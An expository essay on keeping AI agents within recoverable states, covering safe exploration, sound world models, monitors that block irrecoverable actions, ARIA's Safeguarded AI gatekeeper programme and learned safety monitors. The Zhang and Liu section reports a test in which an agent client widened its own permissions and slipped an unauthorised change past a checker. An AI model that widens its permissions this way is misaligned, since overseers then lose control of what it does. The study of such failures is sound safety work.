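Even the weaker condition is hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that always decides it in polynomial time. The proof starts from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the clauses into stages on the robot's way home. At each stage the robot must pass through one of three states, and it can leave a state only if the corresponding alternative is true. The belief gives every assignment the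 same probability. The robot walks from home to a state at the far end and waits there. It has some chance of returning exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, so a fast method for checking safety would also solve 3SAT quickly. The proof needs only this one outbound policy, so the company faces the same difficulty when it checks whether it could recover from what the agent is doing now.

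NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and doesn't rule out a cautious approximation. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the unknown transition probabilities with their averages p and add a negative correction to the safety calculation for each action a in state s:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β [ min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) ].

The more uncertain the planner is about where an action leads, the larger the penalty. The result is a lower bound on the probability of return, which standard planning methods can compute efficiently. In one small grid, the true probability of being able to return after a move was 0.8, but the explorer made the move only when δ was 0.6 or less. In a simulation of Martian terrain, the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so an explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. At δ = 0.98, the constrained explorer learned more than twice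 as much about the terrain as the unconstrained one, measured by the reduction in the map's entropy, and at δ = 0.70 about eleven times as much.

### What the counterexamples do to a set of states

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for policies and give three counterexamples to definitions that might seem more natural. Each counterexample bears on whether a set of world states can be used to define safety.

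A designer can't always just list the safe states and forbid the rest, because whether a state is safe can depend on what the agent does next. In Moldovan and Abbeel's diagram, one policy goes from the start to a state B, continues harmlessly, and is safe at a level of 0.8. Another takes the same action to B but then keeps repeating an action c, which can lead to a sink, a state with no way out, so it eventually ends up there with probability 1. Since both policies pass through B, Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that B is neither safe nor unsafe.

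In the account, c might be a database migration that has a 1% chance of destroying the only copy of the data. At δ = 0.98, the agent is allowed to attempt two migrations, because the copy would survive both with probability 0.99² = 0.9801. A third would lower that probability to 0.9703, which is below δ. The account may look exactly the same before the third migration as before the first.

This is consistent with the recoverable set as defined so far. If the fallback works from B, then B is recoverable, but whether the agent may continue is still open. A filter that tolerates no risk can decide this from the state alone by blocking c every time. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) constructs a set suited to such a filter. The construction starts with the states the agent must be able to return to, adds the safe states from which the agent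 can reach them in one step, and repeats with the enlarged set.

The difficulty arises when the company accepts a small total risk. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, observe that a largest set of states from which success is possible exists when success must have probability one, but not when its probability only has to exceed a threshold. This can be fixed by recording in the state how much of the 2% the agent has already used. The third migration then starts from a different state, which the set can exclude. The monitor must keep this record after each successful migration. If it resets the record to zero every time and the agent performs one migration a day, the database has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 days.

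The second counterexample concerns knowledge. Suppose the agent leaves behind two copies of the customer database, one complete and one damaged. The engineer can't tell which is which, and restoring either one overwrites the other. Some plan recovers the database in either case, but the engineer has to pick one and will be wrong half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel's version has two equally probable models. The way home from B leads through state U in one and through state L in the other, so going to B is unsafe even though a way home certainly exists.

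It is a mistake to accept a different return policy for each model when the engineer carrying out the recovery doesn't know which model is true. The viability kernel has this problem because it allows any way of acting, so a state can be in the kernel of every model even though no single plan works in all of them. The recoverable set of a named fallback avoids the problem, provided the fallback uses only information the engineer can get. The same fallback then runs whichever model is true, so the company can compute the recoverable set under each model and keep the states that belong to all of them.

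A single plan can include looking first. If the engineer can open both copies before restoring one, "check, then restore the complete copy" works in both models. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) represents this by replacing the state x with a pair (x, J), where J is the set of models not yet ruled out by the evidence. After each step, J loses every model in which that step could not have happened. Because the true model never changes, a model removed from J never returns.

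With such pairs, a set of states makes sense again without a named policy. Junges and colleagues show that if one policy succeeds from one state of knowledge and another policy succeeds from a second, then a single policy succeeds from both. This isn't true of the bare states. They also show that when success must have probability one, it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. But the number of pairs grows very quickly. Five unknown yes-or-no facts about the account give 32 models, so J can be any of about 4.3 billion sets. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that deciding whether one policy works in every model is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as 3SAT, and that the policy itself may need memory exponential in the number of models.

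In the third counterexample, the company's restore command is equally likely to be sound or broken, and a broken one fails every time. A planner that averages the two models treats the command as working on half of all attempts, so it calculates a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The true chance is 50%, however often the engineer tries. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise give two equally probable models under which a policy is unsafe, although it is safe under their average. On the simulated Mars, a planner that applied the 0.98 constraint to the average model did as badly as one with no safety constraint.

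A set computed from one best-estimate model may therefore include unrecoverable states, so it isn't a conservative approximation. Adding beliefs to the state fixes this problem as well, because the engineer would learn from one failed restore that the command is broken. But if the company requires a probability below one, the state must include the probability of each remaining model in addition to the set J. These probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

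### Other people as disturbances

The models in these examples stay fixed while the engineer learns about them, but colleagues, suppliers and intruders can do something new at every step. In the definition of the recoverable set, everything they do is a disturbance.

The definition given earlier takes the worst case over disturbances. In the probabilistic form, the disturbances follow a stated distribution and the fallback has to succeed often enough:

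R_δ(b) = { x(0) : Pr( x(k) ∉ F for k = 0, …, T, and x(T) ∈ C ) ≥ δ }, with u(k) = b(x(k)).

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare the two approaches for a finite list of models e, one of which is true throughout. A strategy σ is any way of acting that doesn't depend on knowing the true model. Let q(e) be the probability of model e. Then

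V_worst = sup_σ min_e Pr( success | σ, e ), and V_prior = sup_σ Σ_e q(e) Pr( success | σ, e ).

In the example of the two database copies, if the engineer is 90% sure that the first copy is the complete one, restoring it gives V_prior = 0.9. Against the worst case, the engineer's best option is to toss a coin, so V_worst = 0.5. Bordais and Raskin prove that V_worst always equals the lowest value V_prior can take over all possible beliefs, which here occurs when the belief is 50–50.

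They also prove that, as long as every model has a probability above zero, one value is 1 exactly when the other is. Below 1, the two can differ greatly. With a 99% average success rate, failure can still be certain in a model that has a 1% probability. To guarantee a 99% success rate in that model too, the company would need an average of at least 99.99%.

Probabilities work well for describing disks that fail at known rates, but less well for an intruder, who can wait for a weekend when nobody is on duty. Control engineers often treat even well-meaning people as adversaries. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that systems that work with people are usually analyzed as a zero-sum game in which a "virtual" human tries to make the system fail.

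If such an opponent can do anything at all, no state is recoverable, as with the useless model in which the next state is whatever the disturbance chooses. Much weaker opponents can have the same effect. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, study systems of the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),

where w is the disturbance and both u and w have limits. They consider the states that a controller can keep within bounds for k steps, whatever the disturbance does. This set can only shrink as k grows, and if it is empty for some k, no controller can keep the system within bounds indefinitely. The obvious attack is to choose w = −Bu, which cancels whatever the controller does. In an unstable system, where deviations grow by themselves, the state then leaves its bounds in finite time. The equivalent in the account is an intruder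 with administrator rights who reissues every credential that the script revokes.

Trodden and colleagues show that an attacker can cause failure without enough power to cancel every action. Suppose a faulty job copies itself every night, doubling the number of machines that run it, and the staff can shut down ten machines a day. If someone then starts five more each day, the number stays at five. If someone starts six, it goes from 6 to 8, 12, 20 and 36, and keeps growing. The threshold of five is the staff's daily capacity divided by the growth factor (10/2), which matches the paper's bound for unstable systems. That bound doesn't depend on the size of the permitted region, so raising the limit on machines would only postpone the failure.

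The company must therefore state which disturbances the fallback has to survive. In engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions and behaviour under which it should operate safely. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that early robots designed to withstand the worst possible human decisions could be too cautious.

A workable statement for the account might assume that any colleague can do anything their permissions allow, at the worst possible moment, and that the provider can have one outage of up to an hour. It might exclude intruders with administrator rights, leaving the company with no guarantee if one gets in. Even under this moderate statement, if colleagues have permission to delete the snapshot, every state that needs it for recovery drops out of the recoverable set until the company withdraws that permission.

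### Which saved state to resume, and how

After a failure, a person or program must choose what to restore and what to do next. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, propose a contract for this decision, a set of requirements that recovery software must meet. In their main example, an agent saves an approved document A and later an experimental edit B, which fails a required check. When a tool call then fails, restoring the most recent save would bring back B. Zhang and Liu therefore distinguish a saved state from an eligible one, which the current evidence and rules allow the agent to resume. Eligibility can lapse, for instance when an approval expires.

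Permission applies to a pair: an eligible state and an action from it, such as retrying or making a new plan. Suppose the failed call was an order to a supplier, and nobody knows whether it went through. Document A may still be good, but a retry could place the order twice, so the rules may forbid retrying from A. If the rules permit no pair, the software must stop or call a person. It must also carry out exactly what it decided, keep the evidence, and limit repeated attempts. The tests must include cases where refusing permission is wrong, because otherwise software that always refused would pass.

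In one of four studies by Zhang and Liu, 4 of 16 scripted scenarios had a newer save that the rules excluded. In all four, software that always restored the latest save restored the wrong one, while software that used the eligibility records restored the right one. Both produced valid final results in those scenarios, so a check of the finished work would have missed the error. The same happened with documents written by a language model. The latest-save software resumed from the excluded version in all 20 cases and the other software never did, yet all 40 repaired files passed. Another study measured how much work saving preserves. When the failure came at step eight, starting over took eight extra attempts, while resuming from a save took one with either program.

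The fourth study tested whether the software correctly decided, at the moment of failure, if it was permitted to continue. It used groups of three cases that started from identical data. In one case everything was in order, in another the evidence had expired, and in the last an unresolved outside effect ruled out every way of continuing. The software decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and declining to continue in 24. Zhang and Liu then replaced the client, the component that requests changes, with one that widened its own permissions, and the unauthorised change went through. A checker that had copied its rules from the client accepted the run. A checker using a copy of the rules made before the client existed rejected it, but only after the change had happened.

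The perfect scores show that the software followed the rules Zhang and Liu supplied. They also supplied the failures and kept only the experimental drafts that failed the check, so the score of 20 out of 20 doesn't measure how often real agents resume from bad states. The document tests used one local file and looked for exact strings. No single program combined file restoration with permission at the moment of failure.

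Eligibility also differs from recoverability. Zhang and Liu say it means support under the stated evidence and policy, and they don't claim it reflects objective truth. For the two to match, the company's rules would have to permit a pair only when its action leads from its saved state to C by the deadline, under every disturbance on the company's list. If the rules allowed a retry after every timeout, the software could satisfy the whole contract and still place the same order twice.

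## Modelling the world and computing a conservative set

To write rules that permit only recoverable states, the company has to predict what state its fallback would leave the account in, starting from each state the agent might reach. Nobody can do this byte by byte, so the company has to use a shorter description of the account, such as the number of changes the agent has made and the money left to undo them. Some of the details this description leaves out only make the computed set smaller than necessary, but leaving out others lets unrecoverable states into it.

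### When a simplified description is sound

Write α(x) for the description of a real state x. Many real states share a description. Two accounts with three unreversed changes and $300 left look the same in a model that tracks only those numbers, even if the changes are to different files. Suppose a calculation on descriptions produces a set R̂ of descriptions that it classes as recoverable. The simplification is **sound** if, for every real state x,

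α(x) ∈ R̂ implies x ∈ R(b).

A description therefore belongs in R̂ only if every real state it stands for is recoverable. For example, a description that covers a thousand recoverable accounts and one unrecoverable account does not belong in R̂.

The company can't check this by trying the fallback on every real state, but it can check the parts of the model. Let f̂(z, u) be the set of descriptions that the model allows to follow description z after action u. If the fallback chooses its actions from the description alone, three conditions are enough:

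- The model allows for whatever the real system does: α(f(x, u, d)) ∈ f̂(α(x), u) for every state, action and disturbance.
- A description counts as a failure if any real state it stands for is in the failure set F.
- A description counts as recovered only if every real state it stands for is in the target set C.

Every real run of the fallback then has a matching run in the model. If all the model's runs from a description avoid failure and end in C at the deadline, the real run does too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a probabilistic version of the first condition and calls a model that meets it a sound abstraction.

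The model may also include possibilities that never occur. These can only remove descriptions from R̂, so a model that overestimates what can go wrong still gives a conservative set. But omitting one real possibility can put an unrecoverable state into the set without any sign of an error.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

An account for open-ended work is unbounded, which can mean that its values have no limit, that its work never ends, or that new kinds of variable keep appearing. The standard methods fail only in the last case.

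**Values without limit.** Cloud charges can grow indefinitely. Kittel and colleagues had the same difficulty with economic output in a climate model, because their algorithm works only on a bounded space. They replace each variable x that runs from zero upwards with

y = x/(x_mid + x),

which runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The constant x_mid is the value that maps to ½, and they advise choosing it near the region of most interest, where the method resolves the variable best. If x_mid is $500, a bill of $500 becomes 0.5, one of $4,500 becomes 0.9, and one of $49,500 becomes 0.99. Suppose the company divides this range into 100 equal cells. The first covers about $5, and the last covers every bill from $49,500 upwards. A sound model has to treat that last cell as badly as its worst member deserves. This loses nothing if the company has already ruled out bills of that size.

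The induction behind Simplex proceeds one step at a time, so it applies even if the agent works for years with no time limit, provided the fallback can keep the account in C after the deadline.

Kittel and colleagues also stretch and compress time in different parts of their model, because some of its processes run far faster than others. This doesn't change the viability kernel, which depends on which states a path passes through and not on how quickly. But it would distort a four-hour deadline, so the company would have to add a clock to the state before rescaling time this way.

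**New kinds of variable.** An agent may create an obligation that the company's model has no variable for. For example, the model may list charges and changed files when the agent signs a contract with a supplier, which adds an obligation to the account. The formula for y doesn't help, because it only turns n listed, unlimited variables into n limited ones, transforming each separately, and so can't cover the obligation until somebody lists it.

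More things of a kind the model already covers are easier to handle than things of a new kind. If the agent starts a hundredth machine, the model already has a rule for machines and can track their total hourly cost as one number. A contract needs a new rule, which nobody can write until they notice that the agent could enter into one.

### Credits and changes: 24 states by hand

In a small example model, let c be the number of credits left for recovery, from 0 to 5, and let p be the number of unreversed changes, from 0 to 3, which gives 24 states. The fallback undoes one change per step. This uses 1 credit when one change remains and 2 credits when two or three remain, because the changes have become entangled. The company counts every state with p = 0 as recovered.

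The calculation works backwards from the six recovered states, which have p = 0. With one change left, the fallback needs 1 credit, which adds the five states with p = 1 and c ≥ 1 and brings the total to 11. With two changes left, it uses 2 credits on the first and needs 1 for the second, so it must start with at least 3. This adds three states, for a total of 14. With three changes left, it needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 credits, which adds one state and brings the total to 15. A further round adds no states. The table gives the number of steps recovery takes, with a dash where the fallback runs out of credits.

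| Unreversed changes | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 2 | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| p = 3 | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |

Even when the agent is in a recoverable state, the monitor should allow an action only if the resulting state is also recoverable. Suppose each action costs 1 credit and adds one change, moving the account from (c, p) to (c − 1, p + 1), and the company treats a fourth change as unrecoverable. With no changes outstanding, the agent needs at least 2 credits to act, which four states have. With one change outstanding it needs at least 4, which two states have. With two it would need 6, which no state has, and with three it may not act at all because the next change would be the fourth. So only 6 of the 15 recoverable states allow another action, even before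 the company adds any margin for the time it takes to switch.

An agent that starts with 5 credits and no changes can therefore act twice. It then has 3 credits and two changes, and the fallback spends all 3 credits getting home. A third action would leave the fallback with 2 credits and three changes, and it would need 5 credits to get home.

### A message that cannot be recalled

Suppose the agent can also send email. It offers a customer a year's supply at half price, and the customer can hold the company to the offer. Let m be 0 before the agent sends such an offer and 1 afterwards, and suppose the company counts the account as recovered only if p = 0 and m = 0. The fallback can undo changes but can't recall the message. The enlarged model has 48 states. The same 15 states as before are recoverable among the 24 with m = 0, and none of the 24 with m = 1 are recoverable.

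Suppose the company never added m to its model. The model still has 24 states, and 15 of them still pass. The agent sends the offer when the account has 3 credits and two changes. In a certificate based on the model, the fallback undoes one change for 2 credits and the other for 1, and finishes in a recovered state. The arithmetic is right, and a proof checker would accept the certificate. But the certificate is false about the account, because the customer still has the offer.

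The soundness condition shows where the mistake is. The description (3, 2) stands for two real states, one in which the message has not been sent and one in which it has. The second is unrecoverable, so a sound model without m must reject the description. This is true of all 24 descriptions, so the sound version of the small model has an empty recoverable set.

The company can fix this by adding m to the model, and the monitor then allows changes in six states and messages in none. It can also keep the small model if something outside the agent's control guarantees that m stays at 0, since leaving out a variable is sound when it can't change.

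### Growing a set and shrinking one

The backward calculation has a general form. Start with R₀ = C, assuming that C contains no failures, and repeat

R_{k+1} = R_k ∪ { x ∉ F : f(x, b(x), d) ∈ R_k for every d in D }.

After k rounds, R_k contains states from which the fallback recovers within k steps. In the credits example, if the company allows only two steps, the recoverable set is the 14 states in R_2. When a round adds no states, the set is a **fixed point** of the calculation, so further rounds can't change it.

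The viability kernel has no target to start from, so its calculation begins with every admissible state and removes the bad ones. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses a version in which actions cost money, much as they do here. Given a candidate set K, one round keeps

V(K) = { x ∈ K : x ∉ F, and some affordable action keeps every possible next state in K }.

An action is allowed if it uses no more than the state's remaining budget. Every next state with a probability above zero counts. The rounds must end if there are finitely many states, because each round either removes at least one state or changes nothing. The result is the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever using only allowed actions.

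The credits example also works in this direction. The account fails if changes remain and the fallback has too few credits for its next step, and the fallback's action is the only one allowed. Five of the 24 states fail immediately, leaving 19. The next round removes three states from which the fallback gets stuck after one step. The last round removes the state with 4 credits and three changes, from which the fallback gets stuck after two steps, leaving the same 15 states.

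The two directions differ if the computation is stopped early. A set grown from the target contains only recoverable states at every stage, so the sets of 6, 11 and 14 states are all safe to use. A shrinking set is safe only once the computation finishes, because after the first removal it still contains four states from which the fallback will fail.

### Why a grid can be wrong in both directions

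Credits come in whole numbers, but distance and speed vary continuously, so we can't list all their possible values. The usual remedy is to use a grid of points. The Saint-Pierre algorithm, which Kittel and colleagues use, covers a bounded region with such a grid and approximates the motion near each point by a straight line. It then repeatedly deletes every point from which no action leads close to a remaining point.

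The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the car heading for the wall needs 10,000 points and the three-variable climate model needs a million. Six variables need a trillion, which is about the practical limit. Each yes-or-no fact only doubles the number of states, but an account has far more of them. Adding forty files to the credits model, each either intact or damaged, multiplies its 24 states by about 1.1 trillion. If the probabilities in the model are uncertain, deciding whether a safe policy exists becomes NP-hard.

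A grid that fits in the computer's memory may still give the wrong set. Suppose engineers place a grid point every 15 metres from the wall and classify the car's state by the nearest point. At 20 m/s, the delayed emergency brake needs 50 metres to stop the car. A car 51 metres away could stop, but the nearest point is at 45 metres, so the grid classes the car's state as unrecoverable. At 15 m/s, the brake needs 30 metres. A car 25 metres away is nearest to the point at 30 metres, so the grid classes its state as recoverable, but the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

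The calculation also replaces states with nearby grid points at each step, so errors can build up. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that the usual grid methods become exact only as the spacing shrinks to zero. At any finite spacing, the computed kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and it may include unsafe states. A finer grid makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

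### Methods that stay inside the true set

A grid becomes trustworthy if each cell stands for all the states in it instead of one point. In the credits example, suppose the model records credits only in pairs (0–1, 2–3 and 4–5). With one change outstanding, the pair 0–1 contains a state with no credits, so the whole pair fails. The pair 2–3 fails when two changes are outstanding, and the pair 4–5 fails when three are. The calculation finds 12 of the 15 recoverable states and no false ones. If the model had used the larger number in each pair, it would have found 18 states, three of them unrecoverable. Splitting the three pairs that mix recoverable and unrecoverable states adds the missing states.

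Tabbara and colleagues do this for continuous systems. They simulate the system from the centre of a cell and then draw a margin around the result, wide enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell. They set the width using a Lipschitz constant L, which means that two starting states at distance r lead to next states at most L × r apart. Every cell that touches the margin counts as a possible next state. One extra cell stands for everything outside the modelled region and counts as failure. The method then computes a lower bound on the value function and splits the cells it could not classify. The set it computes lies inside the true set at any resolution. They tested the method on five systems with up to five variables, all modelled without disturbances.

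Software rarely has a useful Lipschitz constant. One mistyped character can make a command delete the company's shared data instead of the agent's temporary copy. When such similar commands can have entirely different results, the margin has to cover almost everything. The extra cell is more useful for the account, because the company could put every effect the model has no rule for into that cell and treat it as failure. This is sound only if somebody notices such effects, and a monitor that doesn't record outgoing email would miss the half-price offer.

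**Barrier certificates** avoid listing the states at all. A barrier certificate is a function B(x) that meets two conditions:

- B(x) < 0 for every state in the failure set.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, b(x), d)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance d in D.

If the fallback starts where B is zero or more, B stays zero or more, so the system never fails. For the car with its brakes already working on a dry road, B can be the distance to the wall minus v²/10. Both terms fall by the same amount in each instant of braking, so B doesn't change. If a wet road can reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², v²/8 can replace v²/10, because B then stays constant at that deceleration and rises when the brakes grip better. This short calculation covers infinitely many states and every road condition allowed for.

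The credits example also has a certificate. Let r(p) be the total cost of undoing p changes, which is 0, 1, 3 or 5 credits for p = 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let B = c − r(p). Each step of the fallback lowers c and r(p) by the same amount, so B stays constant, and lowers p by one until recovery is complete. The 15 recoverable states are exactly those with B ≥ 0. The same condition would work with five million credits.

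A related certificate for systems that involve chance is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. If a supermartingale M(x) is never negative and is at least 1 in every failure state, the probability of ever failing from x is at most M(x). If the company accepts a 2% risk of failure, it can use the states with M(x) ≤ 0.02, though it needs a further condition to show that the fallback also reaches C.

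Finding B or M is usually much harder than checking it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann proposes letting AI systems search for such functions, including neural networks, while keeping the checker small and trusted. If the search fails, the states may still be recoverable. The checker tests B against the model, so c − r(p) would pass whether or not the agent had sent the offer.

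Another way to get a larger set is to start with a small one and extend it during operation. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, do this for systems that switch between modes, each with its own linear equations. Before the system runs, they enclose every path it can take under the fallback controller in a chain of simple shapes. If the chain eventually falls inside shapes already computed and touches no failure state, the region it covers is safe for unlimited time. The shapes are slightly too large and the errors accumulate, so this check can fail even when the controller is safe. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a system can ever reach a given set of bad states.

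If the unverified controller proposes a move out of the proved region while the system is running, the fallback takes over. The software then tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from the state the move would have produced. If it succeeds, it adds that state and every state the fallback would pass through to the proved region, so the same move is allowed next time. If the proof fails, it looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that steers the system back into the proved region. Maderbacher and colleagues applied the method to a simulated racing car.

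In the credits example, the company could begin with the 12 states it proved by recording credits in pairs. If the agent then proposes a move to 3 credits and two changes, which is not among them, the monitor blocks the move and the software checks that state individually. The fallback would pass through 1 credit and one change as it recovers, so the proof adds both states and the set grows to 14. With only 2 credits, the proof would fail, but if the company could get a credit back by cancelling an unused machine, the software might find a patch that cancels the machine first. Because a patch changes the fallback, it can enlarge the set beyond the original 15 states.

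These extensions suit open-ended work because the company needs proofs only for states the agent tries to reach. But they all rely on the same model, so the new proof for 3 credits and two changes would also leave out the half-price offer.

### Can anyone overestimate the open world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper's definition doesn't require the model to be complete, but the model must cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate them conservatively.

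A small change to the credits example shows why a partial model can be enough. Suppose nobody knows whether undoing the last change will cost 1 credit or 2. If the company's model uses 2, it has 12 recoverable states instead of 15, and the agent may act in four of them instead of six. The company loses some freedom, but the smaller set is sound at either price, so the company can use it without finding out how the provider sets its charges.

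But if the price could be anything, only the six states with no changes remain recoverable, and the agent is not allowed to act in any of them. This set is sound but useless for getting work done. Because it is easy for a conservative set to have some members, a good test is how many of its states allow another action.

Dalrymple et al. treat people the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they propose specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against each behaviour in it. The company's assumption that colleagues may do anything their permissions allow defines such a set. Dalrymple et al. also let one system combine strong models of its engineering with weaker models of its social surroundings.

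Their scale of world models starts with having no model at all. A learned black-box simulator is near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are in the middle, and models verified against the laws of physics are near the top. At the very top, no world model is needed because the specification has to hold in every possible world. That can work for a narrow rule, such as a payment program never approving more than its limit, but not for recovery, because no state is recoverable when disturbances are unlimited.

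Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such models can rarely be built for the real world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with the rules, nobody could collect good enough data about initial conditions to prove strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the models some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40% of RNA is unknown. Together with the problem of empty sets, these objections form a dilemma. A bound wide enough to be true of the open world forbids nearly everything, but narrowing it enough to permit useful work requires knowledge that nobody has.

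Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the point about initial conditions. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. But sometimes an overestimate can replace the missing data. The company can't tell whether an outsider has copied an access key from the agent's log file, but it can assume that outsiders have copied every key the agent ever handled, and have the fallback replace them all. This bound is easy to compute and still lets the agent do plenty of work. Replacing the keys protects the account after recovery but can't undo anything an outsider did beforehand.

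One of their main replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, that is about 98% for 20 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This favours recovery claims over claims about a whole project, because the fallback may need only 20 steps from a known state. But somebody has to justify the 0.1%, and there is no obvious way to estimate the chance of error from a variable that nobody thought of.

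They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an intruder needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas the company has to bound the results of everything the agent might do. An agent can also cause serious damage by accident, without predicting anything.

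Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rely on the engineer's intuition instead, since the engineer may also have forgotten about email. An auditor who reads the credits model can see that it has only two variables and ask about messages. But the assumption that the agent sends no messages isn't written in the model, so the auditor has to notice the omission unaided. Writing down a model is therefore better at exposing the assumptions people know they are making than the ones they don't.

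The two sides disagree less about closed settings. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers have built adequate models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as in aircraft, but that this may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. For those systems, they would rely on models that AI systems learn or write. They also accept that specifications are harder to write for more open-ended settings. For now, the critics have the stronger argument about unrestricted agents, because nobody has produced a bound for one that is both defensible and loose enough to permit its work. Their argument is weaker when someone has already limited the agent's possible effects.

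### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such guarantees is the £59 million programme that Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, David Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. AI systems would help experts write mathematical models of the relevant part of the world, teams of people would audit the models, and a verified checker would check the proofs. The programme would demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

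ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it stopped a competition for £18 million of machine-learning research just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first application. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that countries have become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

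The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. Earlier projects on physical systems are continuing until their scheduled end dates. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

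The theory work still pursues the original ambition. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the aim as a language that can "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Ammann wants this language to handle state spaces without a fixed, finite number of dimensions, and to represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. This would help with an account that can hold any number of machines. The company could also use the language to write a rule for contracts or messages, but it would still have to know that it needed one.

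ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, not to a failure to model the open world. The change does move the programme towards systems that are easier to model, such as software, which follows exact rules that people wrote. Ammann's precedent is HACMS, an American military programme whose verified software withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. Verifying software this way used to take enormous labour as systems grew, but AI may remove much of it. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes AI that builds verified software, though he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

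As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on whether people have chosen the right specifications and assumptions, which Ammann says they will need to audit with particular care. In the half-price offer example, the company's error was in its list of variables, and no proof would have found it. Verified software could still help in that case. If a project on containing agents proved that no email can leave the agent's machines, m would stay at 0, and the company could soundly use the model with 24 states.

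## Learning the set from simulated outcomes

The credits model missed the half-price offer because whoever listed its variables left out email. Engineers can instead leave the choice of variables to a neural network. They run an agent many times in a simulator, measure how close each run comes to failure, and train the network to predict from the agent's record of events whether failure is still avoidable. This gives them a safety value function that works on web pages, camera images or text, which have far too many variables for exact computation. Its accuracy depends on whether the simulator behaves like the world and whether the failure labels are right.

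### Turning a record of events into a safety value

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents built on language models. The monitor has no access to the true state x. At each step it receives a text description, such as the contents of a web page, and encodes the recent history of descriptions and actions as a list of numbers, z.

Unlike the account's listing, the history can show that the agent printed an access key into a log file, but not whether an outsider copied the key. More than one world state is therefore still compatible with z. Pandya and colleagues note that a strict analysis would require all of these states to be safe, but they use a single estimate of the state to keep the presentation simple.

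Failure is still a fact about the world and not about the agent's words. The simulator knows x during training, so it can supply the margin g(x), which is negative inside the failure set. The network learns Q(z, a), the smallest margin the system will have if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Training moves Q towards the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation:

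Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), max_a′ Q(z′, a′) }.

Here x′ and z′ are the state and its encoding after the action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

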